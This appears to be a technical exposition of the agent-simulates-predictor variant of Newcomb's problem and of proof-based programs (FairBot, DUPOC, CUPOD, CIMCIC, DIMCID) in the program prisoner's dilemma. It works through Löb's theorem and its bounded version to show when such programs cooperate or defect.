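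ASP is different because the agent already knows the prediction, and knowing it leads the agent to take both boxes. That may be why some people want to solve ASP whether or not it is fair. The commenter who claimed the number-writing game asked why anyone would define a class of problems that excludes ASP if a theory could handle it without doing worse elsewhere. The original questioner expected that a theory that did well on ASP would do badly on other problems. The reply was that a third theory could identify the problem first, then choose between a theory that does well on problems like ASP and one that does well on the rest. But the predictor has to be able to follow the step that identifies the problem, and an agent that takes too long over that step is no easier to predict than before.

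### Whether the agent should take both boxes

One can also accept ASP as a legitimate problem and deny that the agent does anything wrong. By the time it chooses, it has proved that the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing would leave it with nothing.

In an early debate, a critic compared the predictor to a rock. The critic said that the prediction does not depend on the agent's decision, and that the problem stipulates a rock that predicts two-boxing. The program "return 1" faces a different rock, one that predicts one-boxing. On this view, the two agents face different problems, so we can't learn what either should do by comparing their payoffs.

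Thirteen years later, a reply in the same discussion pointed out that the predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent. It predicts two-boxing because this agent will simulate it and then treat the prediction as settled. Another participant granted that the prediction does not depend on the agent in UDT's sense of "depend", but saw no reason to accept that definition here. In the number-writing game, the human's 9 is likewise a response to the kind of agent they expect to meet.

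The critic is right that an agent that has already proved the box is empty can't gain by leaving the $1,000 behind. But someone still writing the agent's program can gain by writing one that never gets into this position. Slepnev and the others were looking for a program, so the comparison with "return 1" is relevant to them.

For the formal versions, one could argue more narrowly that the agent is right to two-box, because its system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent and so the agent can't rely on the prediction. The reader who raised this defence was still uneasy about what the agent proves. Because the agent never one-boxes, "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" are both true. PA proves only the first, though one might expect it to prove both or neither, and the agent has no sign that anything is wrong with its estimate.

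### Repairs for agents that search for proofs

It is easy to write a program that one-boxes in ASP. Slepnev wanted a general theory that gives this answer without treating ASP as a special case, and thought UDT failed because it had "no concept of 'stop thinking'".

One reader suggested an agent that looks for parts of U that provably return the same value as the agent itself. It replaces all of them with the same action and calculates what U then returns. If the agent can prove that A() = P(), replacing both with 1 gives $1,000,000 and replacing both with 2 gives $1,000, so it one-boxes. The reader assumed that the agent could find this proof, but the original difficulty arose because the agent in LaVictoire's version can't prove in advance that the prediction will match its choice.

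The agent can also go wrong if it looks more generally for any function f such that U() provably equals f(A()), and then picks the action for which f is highest. It might first find the constant function f = 1,000, which makes both actions look equally good. If the agent then takes both boxes, U() returns 1,000, so the equation is true. This is another form of the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem.

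Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, applies the idea behind the chicken step to the predictor. The chicken step keeps an agent from proving its own choice, and the diagonal method keeps it from proving the prediction. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent then follows an additional rule:

*Run the proof search for M steps. If it proves that P() = 1, take both boxes.*

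If both systems are sound, this never happens:

1. Suppose the agent proves within M steps that P() = 1. Since its system is sound, P() = 1.
2. The predictor returns 1 only if it has proved that the agent one-boxes. Since the predictor's system is sound too, the agent one-boxes.
3. But the rule makes the agent take both boxes, which is a contradiction.

So the agent can't learn within M steps that the box is full. But it may still be able to prove the conditional sentence "if A() = 1 then P() = 1", which is enough to show that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The hope is that an agent that chooses this way is simple enough for the predictor to understand.

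Wei Dai doubted that the rule could work. If the predictor returns 1, a transcript of its run proves it, and an agent that searches far enough will find that proof. The rule can keep the agent from finding it only by causing the predictor not to return 1. Vladimir_Nesov answered that the agent never searches that far, because it finds the conditional proof early and acts on it. M is very small compared with what the agent could do with all its time.

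Wei Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose choices it should avoid predicting. The reply was that the method is not yet a complete decision procedure. Perhaps an agent should keep all sorts of facts unpredictable in this way, as long as it can still predict them conditional on its own choice. Vladimir_Nesov suggests that this may be what it means to control an event. The post lists proving that both sides one-box in ASP as an open problem.

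### Deciding early

The reply to Wei Dai mainly emphasizes the early decision. An agent that always decides early can in fact succeed without the diagonal rule. Suppose the agent uses PA and the predictor uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent could run much longer than the predictor but always stops after a small number of steps, T.

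1. If the agent returns 1, its whole run takes at most T steps.
2. A transcript of this run proves that the agent one-boxes, and it is short enough for the predictor to find.
3. One-boxing therefore pays $1,000,000.
4. If T is large enough for the agent to find this argument, and it finds no proof of a higher payoff, it one-boxes.

The agent only has to make sure there is a proof for the predictor to find. It doesn't have to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound. The predictor still needs much more time than the agent uses. If the transcript has a million symbols from an alphabet of 50, a blind search may have to check about 10^1,700,000 strings.

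An agent that always stops early will fail at problems that reward long calculations, such as finding the factors of a large number. It would be better to stop early in ASP and keep going elsewhere. To choose between the two by proof, the agent would have to reach a point in its search at which it can prove both of the following:

- It is still early enough for the predictor to find a proof of what the agent does if it acts now.
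- The predictor's search won't produce a false result, so waiting can't get the agent the money from both boxes.

Such a point probably doesn't exist, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The second statement implies that the predictor's system has no proof of a contradiction within the predictor's limit. That system proves the consistency of PA, so if Pudlák's conjecture is right, PA's proofs that the system has no such proof are very long. By the time the agent found one, it would have run far too long for the predictor to follow.

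### Estimates in place of proofs

An agent that can act on probabilities doesn't need a proof that the predictor is reliable. One proposal therefore gives the agent a logical uncertainty engine, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements whose truth it has not yet worked out. The agent uses these probabilities to estimate its payoff conditional on each option, and does this early enough for the predictor to follow.

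For example, suppose the agent thinks it 99 percent likely that the predictor will correctly foresee an immediate decision to one-box. One-boxing now then has an expected value of $990,000. Suppose the agent also expects that if it ran a long simulation of the predictor, it would find the box empty and take both boxes, getting only $1,000. It therefore one-boxes immediately, although it could have found out exactly what was in the box.

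The proposal has trouble when the agent needs the simulation for something else. In one variant of ASP, the agent also has to output a correct simulation of the predictor. It can't finish the simulation early, but it has to choose its boxes early. The proposal's author suggested letting the agent divide its output into parts and decide early which parts to choose separately. It could then choose its boxes at once and leave the simulation to a subroutine that is easy to reason about. This would require a way to decide which divisions to consider and how much computing power to spend on each. The author had no good answer for another variant, in which the result of the simulation serves as a key.

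The agent may also go wrong when the predictor has stronger axioms, even if the agent thinks those axioms are probably consistent. To estimate what two-boxing pays, the agent supposes that it two-boxes and considers what would explain this. It may simply be a two-boxer, in which case the predictor has foreseen this and the box is empty. Or the predictor's axioms may be inconsistent and have led the predictor to predict one-boxing by mistake, in which case the box is full and two-boxing pays $1,001,000.

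Let p be the probability the agent gives to the first explanation and q the probability it gives to the second. Its estimate for two-boxing is

$1,000 + $1,000,000 × q / (p + q).

If one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, the agent prefers two-boxing when q is more than 999 times p. Both numbers can be tiny, so an agent's near-certainty that it won't take both boxes can lead it to take them. For example, an agent that gives the second explanation a probability of one in a million and the first a probability of one in ten billion values two-boxing at about $1,000,900, so it would take both boxes.

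The agent avoids this if it has enough doubt about its own choice, since p is then much larger than q. With p at one in a thousand and q still at one in a million, two-boxing is worth only about $2,000. But the proposer thought such self-doubt would be terrible in problems with several decisions in a row, where an agent has to rely on what it will do later. They would have liked to replace the conditional estimates with something closer to a real counterfactual, but had no coherent way to specify it.

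## Predictor and agent that each act only on a proof about the other

The agent in ASP works out the prediction and then takes both boxes, whatever the prediction is. Suppose instead that the agent takes one box only if it can prove that the box is full, and that the predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent one-boxes. Both find a proof, and the agent gets $1,000,000. This may be surprising, since one might expect neither to find a proof, which would leave the box empty and the agent with $1,000.

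```
P():
    if PA has a proof of "A() = 1":   return 1
    otherwise:                        return 2

A():
    if PA has a proof of "P() = 1":   return 1
    otherwise:                        return 2
```

Let F be the sentence "P() = 1", meaning the box is full, and let O be "A() = 1", meaning the agent one-boxes.

1. From the code of P, PA proves □O → F.
2. From the code of A, PA proves □F → O.
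3. Anyone who has a proof of "O and F" can extract a proof of each half. PA therefore proves □(O and F) → (□O and □F).
4. Lines 1 to 3 give □(O and F) → (O and F).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "O and F".

Both searches therefore succeed, so they end even on an ordinary computer.

Provability logic rules out the pessimistic outcome, in which both searches fail and both programs take their defaults, although it looks just as consistent. We can write the two programs as equations, with O equivalent to □F and F equivalent to □O. A uniqueness theorem in *A primer on provability logic* implies that PA allows only one solution to equations like these, which is that O and F are both true. Making both false would require PA to prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency, which it can't do.

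The agent leaves $1,000 behind after proving that the million is already in the box. Critch discusses the same apparent mistake in a game between two programs that run in separate rooms and print their answers simultaneously. Neither printout affects the other, so a causal decision theorist would tell each program to print the more selfish answer. Critch replies that no program can get the selfish outcome against such an opponent. Likewise, if PA is sound, P fills the box only for agents that one-box, so no agent can collect $1,001,000.

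The program "return 1" also gets the million from this predictor. The two programs can get different results when the prediction doesn't depend on the agent. If a predictor always leaves the box empty, "return 1" gets nothing, while the agent that waits for a proof takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If a predictor always fills the box, both programs take one box and miss the extra $1,000.

### The ordinary proof-based agent still takes both boxes

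*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2014) represents several decision problems as game trees but leaves out ASP, because trees don't capture uncertainty about mathematical facts. In the comments, lackofcheese proposed changing the predictor so that it looks only for a proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it finds none.

One reason for the change was an ambiguity in the original predictor, which looked for a proof of each action. Slepnev pointed out that a sound system can't prove both. The reader answered that for some agents either proof could be valid. An agent that always does what P predicts would make either prediction come true, so the result could depend on the details of P's search.

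The reader hoped that the one-sided predictor would also lead the agent to one-box. Slepnev thought that a UDT agent would still take both boxes, for the same reason as in his version of ASP. The agent still works out what is in the box and takes both, and P's system can still prove in advance that it will. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, so P leaves the box empty. Slepnev and the reader agreed that the agent was again relying on a spurious proof, this time that one-boxing pays nothing. Slepnev concluded that the agent must look for one-sided proofs too.

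That describes one kind of agent, and the reader was right to say that the result depends on its details. An agent that always decides early enough for P to follow it does one-box. The reader also suggested a more general condition, which is that the agent provably one-boxes whenever the box is full. Löb's theorem supports this:

1. Suppose PA proves "if P() = 1, then A() = 1".
2. If PA proves that A() = 1, then P returns 1, by P's code.
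3. By line 1, A then returns 1. So PA proves □(A() = 1) → A() = 1.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 1, and P fills the box.

An agent can meet this condition by running P to the end and copying its answer. If P has a step or length limit, the proof must also fit within that limit. Slepnev warned that not every predictor can discover every true statement about an agent. But with a high enough limit, this agent gets the million even though it simulates the predictor, so simulation alone doesn't explain why the agent in ASP loses. The agent in ASP also takes both boxes whatever the simulation shows.

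### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

Most work on this kind of mutual proof concerns a prisoner's dilemma between two programs. Each player either cooperates or defects, and Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's score by one point and lowers the other player's by two, whatever the other player does. If both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. In the program version, each player is a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. The players move once, so neither can build a reputation or retaliate later.

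Barasz and colleagues call this game analogous to Newcomb's problem. One-boxing is like cooperating, because it costs the agent $1,000 whatever the predictor does, and filling the box is like cooperating in return. The main difference is that the predictor has no payoffs of its own.

The earliest programs to cooperate in this game did so only if the opponent's code was identical to their own. Howard and McAfee each found this solution in the 1980s. But Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other. Even an extra comment in the code would end cooperation.

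FairBot avoids this by looking for a proof about what the opponent does:

```
FairBot against an opponent X:
    if PA has a proof of "X cooperates with FairBot":   cooperate
    otherwise:                                          defect
```

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by the same argument as for the predictor and agent above. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished 2012 draft.

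The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use different axioms. They only need to share a system that is strong enough for Löb's theorem and that proves that each FairBot can prove everything the system proves. For example, one FairBot could use PA plus "PA is consistent" and the other PA plus "PA is inconsistent". The added axioms contradict each other, but the proof of cooperation needs only PA, which both FairBots include.

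The predictor and agent can also use different formal systems. If one uses PA and the other ZFC, the box is full and the agent one-boxes, regardless of which one uses ZFC. When the agent instead compared payoffs, swapping the systems changed its payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,000.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would gain it a point. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a flaw and give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something worse, but it almost certainly won't. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends. A modified program called PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot.

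### Searches with a length limit

FairBot's search has no limit, so it may never end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which stops at proofs of k characters. They compare it with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

```
DUPOC(k) against an opponent X:
    if S has a proof of length at most k of
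        "X cooperates with DUPOC(k)":   cooperate
    otherwise:                          defect

CUPOD(k) against an opponent X:
    if S has a proof of length at most k of
        "X defects against CUPOD(k)":   defect
    otherwise:                          cooperate
```

The limit on proof length matters even against the simplest opponents. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates because no proof of the opponent's defection fits in ten characters. CUPOD(1,000,000,000) defects because a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for such a proof.

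With a large k, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect against each other. Many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily, because it seems the nicer program. If S is sound, a CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, whereas a DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

The proof of both results uses Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. This version concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself", and a computable function f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k.

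*Suppose S proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of length at most f(k), then p(k)". Then there is a threshold K such that S proves "for every k above K, p(k)".*

S has to prove the premise for all k at once, because proving it for each k separately is not enough. For any particular k, S can prove, by checking every string up to length k, that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. So S proves □ₖ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 for each k, but if S is consistent, it never proves 0 = 1.

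The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. We can take f(k) = k, and assume that if S has a proof of length n, then S also has a proof of length at most cn that the first proof exists, for some constant c. The diagonal lemma gives a statement Ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of length at most √k, then p(k)".

1. Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of length at most √k.
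2. With some multiple of log k extra symbols, we can turn it into a proof of "if Ψ(k) has a proof of length at most √k, then p(k)".
3. S can also verify the proof from line 1, using at most c√k symbols.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k). Its length is about √k + c√k plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k when k is large.
5. By the premise of the theorem, p(k) is true.
6. We have shown that if Ψ(k) has a proof of length at most √k, then p(k). This is what Ψ(k) states, so S has proved Ψ(k) for all large k, in a single proof of fixed length.
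7. For a particular k, S only has to insert that number into the general proof, which again costs a multiple of log k. For large k, the result is shorter than √k, and S can prove this.
8. So Ψ(k) has a proof of length at most √k, and by lines 1 to 5, p(k) is true.

For example, suppose k is 10^12 and c is 1,000. Then √k is a million, and the proof of p(k) in line 4 has about a billion symbols, far below the limit. The argument also needs the general proof in line 6 to have fewer than a million symbols.

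The assumption about c is reasonable for practical proof systems, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't depend on it. For their version of PA, they proved only that the number of symbols needed to verify a proof of length n grows no faster than n¹⁶. That bound is enough because the argument can use a much smaller function than √k, such as a power of log k.

### Two DUPOCs cooperate

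Let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)".

1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of length at most k.
2. DUPOC(k) searches all proofs up to that length for exactly this sentence, so it finds the proof and cooperates.
3. Therefore □ₖp(k) → p(k). This follows from the code in the same way for every k, so S can prove it for all k at once.
4. The search limit k grows faster than log k, so the bounded theorem applies. For every k above some threshold, S proves p(k), and if S is sound, two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate.

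The theorem guarantees that there is a threshold but doesn't give its value. Below it, the search may be too short and both programs may defect.

The two programs don't need the same code or the same search limit. Critch proves that they cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and both limits are high enough. Each program's limit must also be higher when its opponent's code is longer, because a proof about the opponent has to refer to that code. The same reasoning lets a predictor and agent of this kind have very different search limits. The agent's greater computing power does no harm here, although it helped cost the agent the million in ASP.

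A blind search would still take far too long, but the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that a version with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer.

They also consider programs that choose at random. Such a program looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these lower bounds are 80 and 81 percent, respectively. So the result doesn't require either side to be certain of what the other will do.

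### Why reversing the default reverses the outcome

For CUPOD, let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p(k) has a proof of length at most k, the search finds that proof and the program defects, which makes p(k) true. The bounded theorem applies as before, so for large k, S proves that the program defects against itself.

| | If the search succeeds | Default | Against itself, k very small | Against itself, k large |
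|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) | Cooperates | Defects | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD(k) | Defects | Cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect |

Each program takes its default action only if its proof search fails. With a large k, the search succeeds, so each program does the opposite of its default. The search succeeds because finding a proof would make its conclusion true, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof therefore exists. Barasz and colleagues note that the programs treat mutual cooperation and mutual defection differently, even though the two look equally stable, because the programs require a proof for one action and not for the other.

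In Newcomb's problem, the counterpart of two CUPODs is a predictor that fills the box unless it proves that the agent two-boxes, and an agent that one-boxes unless it proves that the box is empty. If their proof searches are very short, neither finds a proof, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the searches are long enough, the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes, the agent proves that the box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

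Critch and colleagues apply this to human institutions. Two organisations might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure it will defect. If they then open their records and procedures to each other, each may conclude that the other will defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues suggest that before doing this, organisations should adopt the policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will. This is only an analogy, because the theorem requires each side to reason with something like the rigour of a formal proof.

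### Why most people guess wrong

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against itself. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 percent expected the search to run out and the program to defect. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them got it right at first. He had guessed wrong too. A few people predicted cooperation, but only because cooperating would be better for both programs, which isn't a valid reason.

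The 2022 paper describes three ways of thinking that lead to the wrong answer.

DUPOC(k) searches for a proof about DUPOC(k), and what the program would do with a smaller limit has no bearing on that search. It therefore doesn't help to work upwards from smaller values of k, as some people try to do, in the way one might solve a game with many rounds by starting from the last.

Others notice that either answer seems self-consistent. If the program cooperates, there could be a proof that it does, and if it defects, the search could have failed. But the program is deterministic and always finishes, so only one answer can be right. People then often assume that no proof of at most k characters could settle the question, in which case the program would take its default action.

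A program can prove that its opponent cooperates without an endless regress. The proof uses a general fact about the search, that the program will find a proof if a short enough one exists. The sentence Ψ(k), which refers to its own provability, then replaces the endless series of levels. The most common mistake is to think that the program must prove that the opponent proves that the program cooperates, and so on, through more levels than any finite proof could contain. Programs that ran each other would face this regress.

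All three ways of thinking also suggest that two CUPODs will cooperate, and this is wrong for the same reason.

### Programs that look for proofs of a conditional

DUPOC looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. An agent that considers the consequences of its actions would more naturally ask what the opponent does *if* the agent cooperates. Critch and colleagues describe two programs of this kind:

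- CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Otherwise it defects.
- DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Otherwise it cooperates.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, although each does so only if it proves that its own cooperation implies the other's. A few extra lines turn a short proof that both cooperate into a proof of this conditional for each agent. Both cooperate if they find it, so the bounded theorem applies again. CIMCIC cooperates with DUPOC for the same reason. The corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes if it proves "if I one-box, the box is full". This agent gets the million from the predictor that fills the box only on a proof of one-boxing.

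DIMCID looks like a sensible precaution against exploitation. An exercise in the 2022 paper, marked "easy", is to work out what happens when DIMCID plays against CooperateBot. The answer given is that both cooperate, presumably because CooperateBot never defects, so DIMCID can cooperate without being exploited.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved that this answer is wrong when k is large. For every opponent, there is a value of k above which DIMCID(k) defects. Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects" and let q be "the opponent defects".

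1. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q".
2. Suppose p has a proof of length at most k/2. With a few extra symbols, this becomes a proof of "p or q", which is shorter than k when k is large.
3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, so p is true.
4. This works for all large k at once, so by the bounded theorem, S proves p for every k above some threshold.

The argument uses nothing about q, so it holds whatever the opponent does. Against CooperateBot, the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof of it is spurious in the same way as the proof that leads an agent to take $5 instead of $10. The 2022 paper used a very similar argument to show that two DIMCIDs defect, but it assumed a proof that both programs defect, when a proof that one of them does is enough.

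CIMCIC doesn't have this problem, although it also acts on a conditional that would be true if it defected. If S had a short proof that CIMCIC defects, CIMCIC would find a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cooperate. S would then have proved something false, so if S is sound, it has no such proof. CIMCIC's rule works like a chicken step because a proof that it won't cooperate would make it cooperate, whereas a proof that DIMCID won't cooperate makes it defect, so the proof's conclusion is true.

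The correction also settles how DUPOC fares against DIMCID, which the 2022 paper left open. DIMCID defects for large k, so a sound system has no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and both programs defect.

In Newcomb's problem, the counterpart of DIMCID is an agent that takes both boxes if it proves "if I one-box, the box is empty". With a high enough search limit, it takes both boxes whatever the predictor does. If the predictor runs the agent, one-boxing would pay $1,000,000, and S can prove this in a few lines. The agent never looks for that proof, so it gets $1,000.

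## Cases in which neither side finds a proof

Slepnev's version of ASP does not specify what the predictor returns if it finds no proof about the agent. A reader of his 2011 post complained that this left the problem underspecified, and thought the predictor would find no proof whenever the agent simulates it.

The reader was wrong about Slepnev's predictor, which proves that the agent two-boxes with the help of its axiom that the agent's system S is consistent. Without that axiom, the reader is right. Suppose S is sound and the predictor searches only S, up to a length N far below the agent's limit M. Then the predictor can't find a proof of two-boxing:

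1. Suppose the predictor finds a proof in S that A() = 2. Since S is sound, the agent two-boxes.
2. The predictor leaves the box empty, so the only payoff that S proves for two-boxing is the true one, $1,000.
3. A few more lines turn the predictor's proof into a proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 2,000,000", because the premise is refutable. This proof is still far shorter than M, so the agent finds it.
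4. The agent takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, so it one-boxes. This contradicts line 1.

A similar argument rules out a proof of one-boxing, so the predictor uses its default. The agent's longer search includes a transcript of the predictor's failed search, so the agent knows what is in the box and takes both boxes.

| Predictor's axioms | Proof it finds | Agent gets if the default is an empty box | Agent gets if the default is a full box |
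|---|---|---|---|
| S and "S is consistent" | The agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| S only | None | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The program "return 1" gets $1,000,000 in all four cases. The agent that simulates the predictor gets less in three of the cases and $1,000 more in the fourth. So its computing power lowers its payoff only if the predictor has the extra axiom or leaves the box empty when it finds no proof.

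In LaVictoire's version in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the predictor empties the box by default if it finds no proof of either choice. With the axioms he gives the two sides, the predictor always finds a proof, so this rule never applies. If both sides used PA, the predictor would find no proof, and the rule would cost the agent $1,000,000.

When a predictor finds no proof of what an agent will do, no default works for every agent. Filling the box rewards agents that simulate the predictor and then take both boxes, while leaving it empty gives nothing to an agent that one-boxes after a calculation too complicated for the predictor to follow.

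### DUPOC against CUPOD

In this version of ASP, only the predictor's search fails. When DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") plays against CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") in the prisoner's dilemma, both searches could fail, although each program finds its proof against a copy of itself when k is large. There are four combinations to consider:

| | CUPOD proves that DUPOC defects | CUPOD finds no proof |
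|---|---|---|
| DUPOC proves that CUPOD cooperates | DUPOC cooperates, CUPOD defects | Both cooperate |
| DUPOC finds no proof | Both defect | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates |

Soundness rules out the top left cell, where both programs would have proved something false. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that the bottom right cell is correct for large k, but could not rule out the other two.

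The bounded version of Löb's theorem doesn't help here. Suppose S has a short proof that CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC finds it and cooperates, so CUPOD also cooperates unless it finds a proof of the false sentence that DUPOC defects. To show that the original proof makes its own conclusion true, S would have to prove that CUPOD finds no such proof, which amounts to proving S's own consistency. An attempt to show that both programs defect runs into the same obstacle.

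Critch and colleagues found that an argument from symmetry is not quite valid. The argument is that CUPOD is DUPOC with cooperation and defection exchanged, so the two programs should take opposite actions, and soundness would then leave only the bottom right cell. But exchanging the actions in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. For example, if the system writes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a sentence about cooperation might have a slightly shorter proof than the corresponding sentence about defection, so one search could succeed while the other failed.

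### A proof system that treats both actions alike

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues made the symmetry argument work by constructing a suitable proof system. Their S consists of PA, a symbol *c* for cooperation, a symbol *d* for defection, and this axiom:

*Either c = 0 and d = 1, or c = 1 and d = 0.*

The axiom doesn't specify which of the two holds. S also includes a second copy of the axiom with *c* and *d* exchanged.

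We can take any proof in S and exchange *c* and *d* throughout, an operation that Duclaux and colleagues call transposition. The axioms of PA contain neither symbol, so they stay the same. The two copies of the new axiom turn into each other. Each logical step remains valid because the rules of logic apply equally to both symbols. The result is a proof of the transposed sentence with as many symbols as the original proof.

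A sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by its code number, which contains neither *c* nor *d*. Transposing "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC" would therefore change the action but not the programs, giving "CUPOD defects against DUPOC". To avoid this, Duclaux and colleagues refer to each program by an expression that calculates its code number from the values of *c* and *d*. Swapping the symbols in the expression for CUPOD(k) gives the expression for DUPOC(k).

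The outcome follows in a few steps:

1. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)".
2. The transposed sentence is "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", which is exactly what CUPOD(k) tries to prove.
3. The shortest proofs of these sentences have the same length, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, S would have proved two false sentences. S is sound, so both searches fail.
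5. Each program takes its default action, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every k, whereas the results for self-play need a large k. Transposition also implies that CUPOD(k) defects against itself exactly when DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself. The argument also applies to CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Its transposed program, DIMDID, defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's. When they play each other, CIMCIC defects and DIMDID cooperates.

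The result is exact only because S treats the two actions identically. Suppose that transposing a proof in some other system could add up to 20 symbols. If DUPOC's sentence had a proof of at most k − 20 symbols, CUPOD's sentence would have one of at most k, and both searches would succeed, which soundness rules out. But DUPOC's shortest proof could have between k − 19 and k symbols while CUPOD's had more than k, so the argument would not rule out mutual cooperation for such a k.

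### The same programs in Newcomb's problem

We can turn these programs into predictors and agents by treating a full box and one-boxing as cooperation. Combined with the results for self-play, transposition then gives all four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, provided both sides use the same large k:

| | Agent one-boxes only if it proves that the box is full | Agent one-boxes unless it proves that the box is empty |
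|---|---|---|
| Predictor fills the box only if it proves one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Predictor fills the box unless it proves two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the top right and bottom left cells, neither side finds a proof and the prediction is wrong. The agent in the top right cell takes one box because it can't prove that the box is empty, and gets nothing. The agent in the bottom left cell takes both boxes because it can't prove that the box is full, and gets the highest possible payoff. In the other two cells, both sides find proofs and the prediction is correct.

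In those two cells, each side fails to prove something true. The same happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC defects, and neither proves what the other does. S can prove both facts by writing out the failed searches, but those proofs are far too long for either program to find.

### What it costs to prove that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that when a search fails, S doesn't always have a proof of the failure short enough to fit within the search's own limit, even if the proof needn't list everything the search covers. AntiBot(k) is the prisoner's dilemma version of the agent that two-boxes if it proves that it will one-box. When it plays against itself, it cooperates if S has a proof of length at most k that it defects, and defects otherwise. As with that agent, a sound S has no such proof, so the search fails and AntiBot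 defects.

Suppose that whenever a proof search up to length k fails, S can prove within k symbols what the program does as a result. S could then prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects, which is impossible.

For at least some searches, proving the consequences of failure takes more than k symbols. AntiBot is a special case, because a short proof of its behaviour would change that behaviour. For most programs, no such contradiction arises, and it is harder to determine how long the proof has to be.

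Proving that a search for a proof of a sentence will fail is also different from disproving the sentence. S can prove in a few lines that DefectBot, which always defects, does not cooperate. But it doesn't follow in S that a search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail, because if S were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including that one.

### CupodTrollBot

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD:

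```
CupodTrollBot(k) against an opponent X:
    if S has a proof of length at most k of
        "X is the program CUPOD(k)":   defect
    otherwise:                         cooperate
```

DUPOC(k) is a different program from CUPOD(k), so when CupodTrollBot plays DUPOC, its search fails and it cooperates, whatever k is. DUPOC will cooperate if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Someone reading the two programs would see this at once, but a proof in S has to show that a search up to length k finds nothing.

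Let Con(n) be the sentence "S has no proof of a contradiction of length at most n". DUPOC's task is almost the same as proving Con(k):

- S can quickly prove that DUPOC(k) is not CUPOD(k). A proof that they are the same would therefore lead to a contradiction within a few more lines. So if S proves Con(n) for an n slightly above k, it can conclude that CupodTrollBot's search fails.
- In the other direction, any contradiction would let S prove that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k) in a few more lines. So if S proves that the search fails, it can conclude Con(n) for an n slightly below k.

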